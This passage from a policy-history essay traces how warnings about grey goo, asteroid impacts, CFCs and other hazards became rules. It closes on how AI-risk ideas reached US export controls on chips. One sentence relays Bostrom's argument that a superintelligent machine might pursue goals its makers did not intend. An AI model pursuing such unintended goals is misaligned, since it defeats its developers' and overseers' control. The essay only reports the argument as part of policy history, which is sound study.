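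Drexler was right that Smalley's fingers argument applied to a design Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's question about chemistry was better, and Drexler answered it with general principles and a reference to his own book instead of a worked example. But Smalley went too far in treating the lack of a working method as an admission that none could exist. Neither man had an experiment that could settle the matter.

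Smalley also objected because he had spent a decade campaigning for a national research programme on nanotechnology, the study and use of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, and he thought frightening stories could weaken public support for the programme. In his last letter he wrote, "You and people around you have scared our children."

### From grey goo to particles

The exchange appeared on 1 December 2003. Two days later, President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. Christine Peterson, who founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, had testified to the House science committee that April. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, claimed that lawmakers believed they were paying for his kind of manufacturing, not for stain-resistant trousers. It is hard to know how many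 did, but Smalley said that Drexler's book had started his own interest in the field.

The law required the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to study the responsible development of nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines. It also required a study of the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without any machine to position them. Chemists already knew that this happened, and Drexler's supporters complained that the wording had replaced a request to study his own proposal. The council still discussed Drexler's designs in its 2006 report. It was much more open to them than Smalley had been, saying that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems would work and recommending experiments.

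Britain took a similar path. In 2003 newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, and that June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. In their report of July 2004, the two academies said they had found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating machines were possible, and they put the subject in an appendix. They gave much more space to nanoparticles, which manufacturers were already adding to sunscreens. Nanoparticles have more surface area for their weight than larger particles and can reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot. In early experiments, carbon nanotubes had damaged the lungs of rodents.

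The report recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, that an independent committee check them before companies used them in consumer products, and that nobody deliberately release them into the environment until more was known. The European Union later adopted some of these ideas. Since 2013, for example, cosmetics sold there have had to list nanomaterials on the label.

Officials were right to put particles first, because workers were breathing them in and toxicologists could test them on animals. In 2008, a study in mice found that some long nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation. Drexler also revised his own warning in 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular factories would not need free-roaming replicators, so an accidental outbreak was unlikely, though somebody might still build dangerous machines on purpose.

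But none of this research on particles addressed whether Drexler's machines were feasible. He had asked for an independent review of that question, and many people in the field, who had budgets to protect, dismissed the idea without one. Nobody has built an assembler since, so the lack of a review has done no harm so far. Still, a government that wanted to know whether to worry about assemblers learned very little from studies of the particles in sunscreen.

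### A hazard astronomers could count

An asteroid impact is a natural hazard rather than a technological one. The warning about it is still useful here because the disaster was just as unfamiliar to the officials who had to prepare for it.

Fletcher Watson estimated the rate of impacts in 1941 from the first three Earth-approaching asteroids discovered. Few people took much interest until the Alvarez paper. In 1989 an asteroid passed close to the Earth, and a society of aerospace engineers urged the House science committee to act. The following year the House told NASA to study how to find such objects and, separately, how to deflect them.

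The first study, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* of 1992, concentrated on asteroids more than 1 kilometre across. Dust from such an impact could cool the whole Earth and destroy harvests, much as soot would in a nuclear winter. NASA estimated that these impacts happen between once and several times in a million years, or at least a 1 in 10,000 chance in any century. If one came every 500,000 years and killed a quarter of the 5.5 billion people alive in 1992, it would average 2,750 deaths a year. Officials could compare that figure with deaths from floods or plane crashes, but nobody could calculate an equivalent for grey goo or nuclear war.

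The first step was also cheap. Six telescopes and a coordinating centre would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The network would find over 90% of the large asteroids in two decades, whereas a nearly complete survey would take more than a century at the existing rate of discovery.

A search for asteroids is useful even if it finds none that threaten the Earth. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can usually say whether it could hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Most of the risk reduction that NASA promised, up to 75% over 25 years, would come from ruling out asteroids this way. If one were on course to hit, there would probably be decades to respond.

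Congress could therefore pay for the search without settling the more controversial question of what to do about an incoming asteroid. Teller and other weapons scientists were interested in using nuclear explosives against one. Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

Even with these advantages, nobody built the six telescopes. In July 1994 the pieces of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth. Like the ozone hole, the collision was a focusing event that hurt nobody. The House committee told NASA to produce a plan by February 1995 for cataloguing all the large objects. The plan's strongest supporter on the committee was George Brown, who had a physics degree. The comet made the danger much harder to ridicule, though the policy had begun four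 years earlier, when Congress asked for the first study.

In 1998 NASA accepted the goal of finding 90% of the asteroids larger than a kilometre within ten years. According to *NASA's NEAR-EARTH OBJECT (NEO) OBSERVATIONS PROGRAM*, NASA could not afford a new network of telescopes, so it relied mainly on existing observatories. It reached the goal by the end of 2010, about two years late. None of the large asteroids found so far is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

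### The harder goal

In 2005 Congress set a second goal, to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres across, which are large enough that one could devastate a region, by 2020. NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 11,373 of these asteroids as found and estimates that another 14,000 remain to be found, which puts the share found at about 45%. In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer put it at about 40%, according to The Washington Times (2026). The number found had not fallen, so the lower figure must reflect rounding or a higher estimate of the total.

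Smaller asteroids are much fainter, and telescopes on the ground cannot look close to the Sun. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to detect their heat. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), by the agency's Office of Inspector General, reports that budget constraints raised the telescope's expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its planned launch from 2026 to 2028, though NASA is aiming to launch as early as September 2027. In October 2026 engineers were still preparing its sunshade. After launch, the telescope will need 10 to 12 years to complete the search, so NASA probably won't meet the 2020 goal until the late 2030s. The new Rubin Observatory in Chile will help. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) estimates that its main survey will find about 72% of the objects.

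Asteroids can still approach Earth undetected. In 2020 astronomers discovered one between 50 and 200 metres wide only after it had passed inside the Moon's orbit. The inspector general calculated that it could have hit with the energy of 200 megatons of TNT. NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, but has no spacecraft ready to do this in an emergency.

### Why the asteroid search got further

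The asteroid warnings had more effect partly because the evidence for them was stronger. Astronomers had craters, a catalogue of asteroids and eventually a collision shown on live television. Nuclear winter rests on well-understood physics, but only a nuclear war could test the whole theory, and Drexler's assemblers could not be tested at all.

Cost is the main reason the first asteroid goal succeeded and the second has not. NASA could pursue the first largely with existing telescopes, whereas the second needed a new one costing more than a billion dollars. NASA had both goals, and the same committee in Congress supported them. The strength of the evidence does not explain the difference either, since the evidence for smaller impacts was, if anything, stronger. In 2013 an asteroid only 18 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people.

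Hardly anyone opposed the asteroid search, and the weapons laboratories saw a possible use for nuclear weapons against asteroids. Sagan, by contrast, was telling the armed forces that their main plan might destroy the country it was meant to protect. Drexler faced no military opposition, but he needed the support of chemists who feared they would lose their grants because of his warning.

There was also an agency responsible for asteroids. Congress could give NASA a numerical target and a deadline, and ask about its progress each year. Chemical and workplace regulators could similarly take on nanoparticles because they already checked substances for toxicity, but no agency was responsible for hypothetical nanomachines. For nuclear winter, the Defense Department controlled the war plans, while civilian scientists did most of the climate research. Even for asteroid defence, only one full-time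 civil servant, helped by a contractor, oversaw the work at NASA as of May 2025.

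## Which channels, people and moments made the difference?

The table compares the main warnings and dates each from when it reached the public or someone able to act on it. A "binding rule" can be a law, a treaty, a condition on public money, or an official order or target. CFCs have two rows because the American ban came nine years before the treaty.

| Danger | First warning | First binding rule | Years between | Main channel | Main intermediary | Harm observed by then? |
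|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | 1971 | 1975, interim NIH rules | 4 | Funder's conditions | Paul Berg's committee | No |
| CFCs, United States | 1974 | 1978, spray-can ban | 4 | Hearings | Federal task force | No |
| CFCs, worldwide | 1974 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 | Joint assessment, then talks | UN Environment Programme | Over Antarctica, cause unproven |
| Global warming | 1965 | 1997, Kyoto Protocol | 32 | Assessments | Villach scientists, then the IPCC | Warming, yes |
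| Risky pathogen experiments | 2004 | 2012, US funding policy | 8 | Commissioned advice | NSABB | No |
| Made-to-order DNA | 2004 | 2024, US funding condition, replaced 2026 | 20 | Funder's conditions | NSABB | No |
| Mirror bacteria | 2024 | 2026, US funding ban | 2 | Eminent signatories | The signatories themselves | No |
| Atomic bombs | 1936 | None; governments built them | – | Confidential memoranda | MAUD Committee, Mark Oliphant | No |
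| Older warheads in fires | 1974 | 1990, order on one missile | 16 | Engineers inside the programme | Gordon Moe, John Glenn | Accidents, no nuclear blast |
| Nuclear winter | 1983 | None | – | Press | Carl Sagan | No |
| Self-copying machines | 1986 | None | – | Books and press | Foresight Institute | No |
| Asteroid impacts | 1989 | 1998, NASA search goal | 9 | Hearings and a commissioned study | George Brown's House committee | No, except a comet hitting Jupiter |

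Some of these dates are debatable. Gene splicing, for instance, would have taken five years if we counted to the full NIH guidelines of 1976. A dozen rows are far too few for statistics, and they come only from warnings that left good records. Still, the three quickest rules all cost little. They covered research grants, a product with cheap substitutes, and an organism nobody was selling. But low cost can't be the whole explanation, because tying grants to screened DNA was also cheap and took twenty years.

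### Assessments, and a law that used one

Governments commissioned assessments of most of these dangers, with uneven results. The 1985 ozone report gave both sides of the treaty talks the same science, and NASA's 1992 asteroid study gave Congress a plan with a cost estimate. But the National Academy's 1983 climate report recommended more research, and the study the White House ordered during its 2014 pause on gain-of-function experiments did not settle the debate over them.

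The acid rain research programme was a clearer failure. Pielke and Betsill (1997) compare it with the ozone case in *Policy for science for policy*. Congress created the ten-year programme in 1980 and asked it to help officials choose between policies. A small group was supposed to do this and to report in 1985, 1987 and 1989. A new director moved the programme towards natural science, and the group ceased to exist before finishing a report. The programme's first assessment came out two years late. Critics thought the science was first-rate but attacked what the summary emphasised and left out. The final assessment came too late to inform the debate on the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. A review board found that the programme had spent less than a tenth of its money on assessment.

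Congress decided in advance what ozone research would be used for. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger public health. Two members of Congress later tried to remove this requirement, but Senator Robert Stafford led the effort that stopped them.

The Reagan administration did not want to regulate CFCs, but the EPA's previous head had formally acknowledged their danger in a 1980 notice. In May 1983 the Natural Resources Defense Council told the agency it would sue unless it acted. Officials considered withdrawing the notice, but a court could review that decision, so they would have needed scientific evidence that CFCs were safe. Some of the EPA's scientists resisted making that case. The council sued in November 1984. Lee Thomas, who took over the agency in early 1985,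 soon agreed to negotiate, and the settlement committed the EPA to new research, a series of workshops and support for the Vienna Convention.

Thomas made that choice before British scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985. Pielke and Betsill conclude that the law, not the hole, brought the EPA back to the subject. They are persuasive about the order of events, but the two sides settled only in December 1985, when everyone involved knew about the hole, and that knowledge may have made the agency more willing to agree. Uncertainty usually helps whoever wants to wait, but the clause made waiting legally risky because the EPA could not show that CFCs were harmless.

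Assessing technology differs from assessing nature because the experts can change the answer to their own question. An engineer can do so by finding a workable substitute for an ozone-depleting chemical, while a scientist who estimates climate sensitivity doesn't change the climate. Parson, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts the engineers who advised on the Montreal Protocol with the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions. The IPCC organised its chapters around broad themes and drew its authors mainly from universities, governments and campaign groups, and government representatives then negotiated the summaries line by line. Hardly anyone from the affected industries took part in the IPCC group. Companies joined the ozone panel because they faced a legal deadline, learned where the market was going, and could compare notes without breaking antitrust law.

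### Funders and signatories

Conditions on research funding produced some of the quickest rules, because a funder can act without a new law. The NIH adopted the Asilomar statement the day after the conference. But these conditions bind only people who take the money, so they did not apply to the Soviet weapons programme and still do not cover private laboratories. Funders must also be willing to impose them. American officials were advised in 2006 to require grant-holders to buy DNA from companies that screen orders, but issued voluntary guidance instead.

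Prominent scientists have had mixed success in influencing decision-makers. Berg and his colleagues halted two kinds of experiment worldwide in 1974, and 38 scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 got them included in a funding ban within nineteen months. A letter signed by Einstein led to a small committee. The petition that Szilard and 69 colleagues signed in July 1945 never reached Truman, and a complaint by more than 700 microbiologists in 2005 did not change how the NIH divided its money. The scientists who succeeded in 1974 and 2024 were offering to restrict research in their own field, including some of their own work. The unsuccessful petitioners were asking others to give something up and had no control over whether they did.

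### Researchers inside government

Haas expects a network of experts to gain lasting influence when its members hold power inside administrations. For example, scientists at the EPA would not argue that CFCs were safe, and no outside expert could have stopped the agency from making that argument. Many of the scientists at Villach in 1985 also worked for governments, and the chairman was a senior Canadian official.

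Working inside a weapons program did not give researchers enough influence over policy. Roosevelt excluded the Manhattan Project physicists from it, and Sandia engineers spent sixteen years trying to fix older warheads. Researchers seem to have influence when a decision requires their cooperation. By 1945 the army had nearly finished its bomb and needed no advice on whether to use it, but in 1983 the EPA needed researchers to help it make a scientific case.

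Haas also describes a limit on expert networks. In the same collection of articles, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped design the British and American economic settlement after the Second World War. He found that experts could agree only on matters removed from day-to-day politics. That description fits the containment of bacteria in 1975 fairly well but has never fit energy policy.

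### Stories, newspapers and hearings

Stories drew attention to germ attacks and grey goo but didn't provide policies for dealing with them. President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, but he got practical suggestions from the specialists who briefed him afterwards. Grey goo helped prompt a British inquiry, which focused mostly on nanoparticles.

Stories are the least reliable channel, because a story can persuade people whether or not it is accurate. *The Population Bomb* was as gripping as any other and was badly wrong. Exercises such as Dark Winter have a similar weakness, because the designers choose the assumptions and the players cannot object to them.

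Hearings led to rules when the committee holding them had something to legislate. A House committee held a hearing on CFCs in December 1974, six months after Molina and Rowland published their paper, and two more committees had held their own by the following September. Meanwhile, a federal task force reported that CFCs were "a legitimate cause for concern" and sent its findings to every member of Congress. The task force had also asked the Justice Department who could regulate CFCs. The department's lawyers replied that three agencies could cover most consumer sprays but that no agency had authority over commercial and industrial ones, so Congress knew which gap in the law it had to fill.

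Newspaper coverage likewise helped most when it reached a particular person with a decision to make. One senator noticed Gordon MacDonald's article on synthetic fuels and asked the Academy for advice. The Washington Post's story on unsafe warheads came out after Senator Glenn had taken up the matter and a few weeks before the defence secretary acted. Sagan's article on nuclear winter went out with Sunday newspapers across the country, but there is no public sign that it changed a war plan.

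### Companies that come to want rules

DuPont supported an international limit on CFCs because it wanted its rivals to face the same limit, and DNA manufacturers now ask Congress to make screening compulsory for the same reason. Biogen preferred a city with settled rules on gene splicing because it wanted to know what rules it would face.

In each of these cases the warning came first and the companies changed sides later, so their support explains how quickly a rule was adopted and what it required better than why it was first proposed. Companies also tend to favour rules that suit their own products. The chemical companies replaced CFCs partly with HCFC-22, which governments soon had to restrict as well. Some industries never change sides. Most coal and oil companies had no substitute to sell and little to gain from binding limits.

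### What an intermediary adds

An intermediary can choose who hears about research, while a scientific paper reaches whoever reads the journal. In several cases, the right audience was one person. Mark Oliphant bypassed the official who had filed away the MAUD report and took its findings to others. Gordon Moe's half-hour meeting with Senator Glenn did more to make warheads safer than years of briefings to thousands of other people.

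An intermediary can also give decision-makers a specific decision to make. The Natural Resources Defense Council wrote to the EPA citing the section of the law that the agency was breaking, whereas Molina and Rowland's chemistry had not identified a specific action for an official to take.

Finally, an intermediary can vouch for the source, which matters because few officials can check a calculation themselves. Berg's committee had the National Academy of Sciences' name behind it in 1974, so funders and journalists could see that it spoke for more than a few worried biologists. The French physicists knew of no such backing for Szilard's 1939 secrecy plan, which made it easier for them to refuse.

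In the United States, think tanks are now a major channel between research and government. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traced citations among about 2 million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited documents that contained scientific references, these came most often from think tanks, while cited documents without such references usually came from other parts of government. The threshold was low, at a single scientific reference, but the pattern held across subjects and over time and was especially strong in Congress.

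A researcher who uses a think tank to deliver a warning may align it with one party and lose the other party's attention. Congressional committees cite left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats are in charge and right-leaning ones more when Republicans are. Think tanks cite their own side about five times as often as the other. Kim and colleagues found that documents citing scientific work, especially influential work, were less confined to one side, though this is only a correlation.

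### What experiments have found

Historical cases rarely show what officials would have done without the research. An experiment can, if chance determines who receives it.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian municipalities. In one, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then get the result of a real evaluation by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, and by more when the study was large, but about a quarter did not change their estimates. They gave American studies as much weight as studies from poorer countries.

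The other experiment measured what mayors did, and covered 1,818 who were going to a national convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk on trials showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. About 38% of them came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. In the control group, 32% were. Attending the talk raised the chance that a municipality sent the letters by 10 percentage points, or about a third.

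That is a large effect for a 45-minute talk, but it applies only to mayors who attended. If the talk made no difference to those who did not attend, the invitation raised adoption by only about 4 percentage points among all those invited. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation from the same people might have worked just as well without any evidence behind it. The speakers had the backing of a municipal association that mayors already trusted, so the result is partly evidence that trusted intermediaries help.

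The Brazilian result seems to conflict with the American city trials, in which clearly successful changes were hardly more likely to be kept than failed ones. But the American departments already had the results and often did nothing with them, while many of the Brazilian mayors had not heard about the letters until researchers told them. The talk also went directly to the person in charge.

Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, tested an approach closer to the work of an intermediary. Their 2019 trial included 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. Staff asked each office in the intervention group what it needed to know about child and family policy, then trained researchers with the right expertise and introduced them to the office. The other offices received publicly available material.

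In the trial, about 23% more of the intervention offices introduced a bill that mentioned research. Their staff also valued research 7% more as a way of understanding issues, but no more as a direct basis for policy or as support for positions they already held. The measure of success is generous, because the coders counted any bill that referred to evidence or called for new studies. In climate policy, calling for more studies was for years a way of postponing a decision. Most bills that are introduced also never become law. Several of the trial's researchers had designed the programme they were testing.

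### What gets cited, and what people say gets in the way

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined the research cited in 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from ideological think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Even when two documents had nearly identical titles, the parties tended to cite different papers. One left-leaning and one right-leaning report on the minimum wage cited 62 papers between them, only one of which appeared in both.

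Committees also prefer established work. Nearly half of the papers they cited were among the top 5% in their field and year by scientific citations. The cited papers averaged about eight years old, and fewer than 2% were preprints (papers released before peer review). In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that papers cited by both parties were older still and even less likely to be preprints. In computer science, the number of papers cited by both parties was only 20 to 25% of what it would have been if party made no difference.

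A warning about a new technology usually has none of these advantages, and waiting eight years for citations would defeat its purpose. But formal citations reflect only part of what officials hear. The CFC paper was six months old when Congress held a hearing on it, and the Frisch–Peierls memorandum was secret and had no citations.

Officials and researchers give similar explanations for why research goes unused. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covers 145 studies from more than 59 countries. The most common complaint, found in 63 studies, was that people could not get hold of the research. The next most common were unclear, irrelevant or unreliable findings (54 studies) and bad timing (42). Collaboration between researchers and policymakers helped the use of research in 49 studies and hindered it in only 8.

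These counts measure how often people mention a factor, which may differ from how much it matters. Most of the studies were about health. Of the 145, 109 relied on people's perceptions, while only 14 used documentary proof and 11 used direct observation. A politician who disliked a finding may tell an interviewer instead that it arrived late. Oliver and colleagues complain of a "remarkable dearth" of reliable evidence about how policymakers use research.

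### From reminder letters to unseen harm

A mayor who hears about tax reminder letters can look at trials from other places, try the letters cheaply, see within a year whether more people pay, and stop if they do not. Almost the only people who lose are those who were avoiding tax. None of this holds for a forecast that a new technology could cause a disaster. No trials exist, the cost of acting falls on identifiable companies or laboratories, and if the policy works, the only result is that the disaster does not happen. The Brazilian officials trusted large studies more than small ones, but a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no cases to study. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether information would be enough to get an expensive policy adopted, even a well-tested one.

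The congressional trial may be a somewhat better guide, because it mainly changed how staff thought about issues, and speculative research depends heavily on that kind of use. However, congressional staff are already familiar with child poverty and can call a school or a clinic to check what a researcher tells them.

When officials cannot check a claim, they have to rely more on the person making it. This gives intermediaries more influence over speculative warnings than over tested policies. This reliance helps wrong warnings as much as correct ones, and it also helps reassuring claims. For example, supporters of deeper CFC cuts could not refute RAND's low estimate of what was feasible.

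### Does it take a disaster?

Six of the nine rules in the table came before anyone had observed the harm on Earth, so the common claim among people who study policy that governments act only after a disaster can't be generally true. Disasters do seem to matter for large spending. American spending on civilian biodefence rose steeply only after the anthrax letters, although experts had been giving much the same warnings for years. Most of the rules that came without a disaster cost little, or applied to a small group of people who had largely agreed to them.

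The Montreal Protocol is the best counterexample because it imposed real costs on large companies. The ozone hole was alarming, but it had not visibly hurt anyone, and the negotiators did not treat it as proof.

Accidents don't guarantee action either. Bomber crashes in 1961 and 1968 led engineers to study how to make nuclear weapons safer, but most of the older weapons stayed in service unaltered for another two decades. Disasters can also lead governments to fund whatever plan is ready, even one for a different threat. After anthrax was sent through the mail, for example, the US government ordered smallpox vaccine for every American.

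### A ready proposal or new evidence?

The 1985 Villach conference is the strongest evidence that having a proposal matters. Franz points out that the meeting's background report gave a wider range of possible warming than earlier assessments, up to 5.5°C, and projected that carbon dioxide would double somewhat later. The advice became bolder even though the evidence on these points had become less certain and less urgent.

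The prospects for a climate treaty had changed more than the science. In 1983 the National Academy's climate committee had doubted that governments could agree on one, citing the ozone layer as a problem on which even modest progress would take decades. By the time scientists met at Villach, governments had signed the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer, which could serve as a model for a climate treaty.

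Biosecurity shows the same pattern. The American policies of 2012 and 2026 both rely heavily on a list of experiments from 2004. The list was already available for officials to adopt when a dispute over bird flu, and later a change of government, gave them reasons to act.

New evidence strongly affected how strict the rules were. Governments went from halving CFCs to abolishing them within three years, after scientists tied the ozone hole to chlorine. When scientists lowered their predictions of ozone loss in the early 1980s, the case for further American rules weakened. The NIH relaxed its gene-splicing guidelines after experts concluded that the usual laboratory bacteria could not cause an epidemic. So a proposal seems to matter more for whether a rule appears at all, and evidence for how strict it is.

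By 1974 the Sandia engineers had a tested design, a written request and burned circuit boards. These were not enough to get the work approved, because the people who could have approved it wanted to spend the money on other things.

### Keeping early work alive

Early proposals are usually wasted unless someone keeps pressing them until there is an opportunity to act. Robert Peurifoy and his colleagues pressed for safer warheads from 1974 until 1990. Specialists kept DNA screening under discussion for two decades, so a strict draft already existed when worry about AI gave the White House a reason to act.

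A law can have some of the same effect. Stafford's defence of the 1977 ozone clause helped to keep it in force, so it was still there when lawyers wanted to use it six years later. The acid rain programme also had a legal duty to produce useful assessments, but nobody sued when it failed to. Pielke and Betsill think the lack of legal action helps to explain why the programme was poorly managed for so long.

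Scientific findings depend less on continued advocacy. James Lovelock thought the CFCs he had measured were harmless, but Molina and Rowland could still start from his measurements. The warning about mirror bacteria hardly needed advocates, since the government was already writing a ban.

Persistence probably works less often than histories suggest. Peurifoy's sixteen-year campaign is well known because it eventually reached a senator, and an engineer who gave up before reaching a decision-maker would be much harder to find in the records.

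## How did ideas about advanced AI get from research institutes into government?

In 2014 Britain's chief scientific adviser published a report on innovation and risk, with chapters of evidence from outside experts. In one chapter, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) asked policymakers to consider technologies that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005.

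Beckstead and Ord had little evidence about AI. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers had answered a survey on its future. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2050, and an 8% chance that the result would be "extremely bad". Beckstead and Ord warned against taking these figures at face value, because people who build AI are not experts in forecasting its effects on society. They also described a 2009 meeting at which leading researchers mostly doubted that anyone would lose control of AI. They concluded only that nobody could rule out the risk, much as Berg's committee had thought about gene splicing in 1974. They asked for more research and for the government to include AI in its "horizon-scanning", the routine search for distant problems. According to the volume, its chapters were not government policy, so the warning had reached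 only the first level, "noticed".

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year and reached a much larger audience. It argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals its makers had not intended, and that the makers might have only one chance to get its goals right.

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that also started in 2014, borrowed its method from the gene-splicing scientists. It held a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015 and another at Asilomar in 2017. The second produced 23 voluntary principles for AI, which thousands of people signed. Blue and Hogan object that many of the principles are vague and that the process let the technology's developers set the terms of the debate. The principles also had no body like the NIH to enforce them, because private companies were funding much of the leading work on AI.

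### Why computing power?

Governments found an idea about hardware easier to use. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", which comes from specialised chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects that few companies can make.

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Hwang was among the first to explain what the role of computing power in AI meant for policy. A 2016 White House report had mentioned computing power only in passing, as one cause of recent progress. Hwang called hardware a "tangible point of control" and expected governments to use export controls. He also warned that this control might not last, since anyone worried about access to chips would have reason to develop methods that need fewer of them.

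Leung wrote her Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), while at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). It made a similar forecast based on the history of American policy on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. As these technologies matured, the government repeatedly tried to stop companies and researchers from passing them to foreign adversaries. Leung predicted that it would do the same with AI, through tools such as export controls, and that researchers would lose political influence.

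The fullest version of the argument comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They identify four useful properties of compute:

- It is detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity.
- It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply a chip.
- It is quantifiable, because chips perform a measurable number of operations per second.
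- Its supply is concentrated. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors, and TIME says that Nvidia controls more than 90% of the American AI chip industry.

A government could use these properties to see who is building powerful systems, to direct chips towards some uses and away from others, and to enforce rules. But Sastry and colleagues list serious weaknesses. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable systems with less compute, and some small, specialised models may be dangerous. Monitoring could also expose private data or concentrate power in a few hands. The paper explains the reasoning behind compute policies, but it appeared after the American government had adopted its first two, so it cannot have caused them.

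### From Georgetown to the White House

Ideas about advanced AI reached government mainly through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. CSET produced a guide to the semiconductor supply chain that showed where the United States and its allies had the most leverage, and a companion paper on how to keep that leverage.

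The Wire China (2025) interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about what happened next. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had co-authored CSET reports calling for tighter control of chips and the machines that make them. Chris McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress that recommended export controls on China in 2021. By then all four and Matheny had joined the Biden administration, in the National Security Council or the White House science office.

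The new administration had asked for work on chipmaking equipment before it took office. The former researchers developed a plan that also covered AI chips themselves, and Chhabra got several departments to cooperate. Biden approved the controls by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, were slow. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip.

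In August 2022, China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. That month the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips to China. The full export controls followed on 7 October. They restricted sales of high-performance chips and of chipmaking equipment, and officials would normally refuse a licence for China. A former official said the missile exercises made the need for speed clearer but did not cause the controls.

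The same people developed the proposal, took government jobs and turned it into a rule, so they did not need an intermediary to explain their research to officials. This is close to Haas's account of how experts gain lasting influence. Several have since changed jobs again. ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* introduces Chhabra as head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic.

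| Person | Research post | Government post | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of CSET | White House, 2021–22 | Head of the RAND Corporation |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET | White House, including as special adviser on AI | Johns Hopkins University |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET | National Security Council | Anthropic |
| Chris McGuire | National Security Commission on AI | Biden administration | Council on Foreign Relations |

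### Fear of AI or fear of China?

Competition with China alone could explain the export controls on AI chips, without any influence from AI researchers. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, the former defence official Colin Kahl dates the turn towards competition to President Trump's first term. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) describes Biden tightening controls that began under Trump. In 2019 and 2020, Trump's officials restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC and pressed the Netherlands to withhold its best chipmaking machines from China. They also used an obscure rule that extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Biden's staff later used the same rule for AI chips.

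Biden's officials gave strategic reasons in public for the export controls on chips. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats this as the aim behind the controls. Officials could share that aim without believing in superintelligence.

But rivalry with China doesn't explain why officials singled out AI chips. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found in dozens of interviews that strict control of AI exports appealed particularly to national security officials and analysts who expected AI to become dramatically more powerful soon. A lead of a year or two matters much more if AI will soon help to build better AI. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* also connects the policy to scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use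 more compute. Buchanan helped design the controls, so he has reason to emphasise his team's foresight.

In The Wire China, McGuire credited researchers with noticing a "chokepoint" in the supply chain and the Trump administration with showing that the government had the legal tools to exploit it. Without the research institutes, the United States would probably still have restricted chipmaking equipment, since it had already begun to, but the ban on AI chips would probably have come later or been narrower. One industry analyst called the ban one of the biggest surprises in the 2022 rules.

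The policy also served a narrower purpose than many researchers had in mind. Governments could work together to slow dangerous projects by controlling chips, or one government could use that control to get ahead of another. Sastry and colleagues warn that export controls can worsen international tensions. Like the early warnings about atomic bombs, the argument that compute brings power also gave officials a reason to want more compute.

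### The number in the executive order

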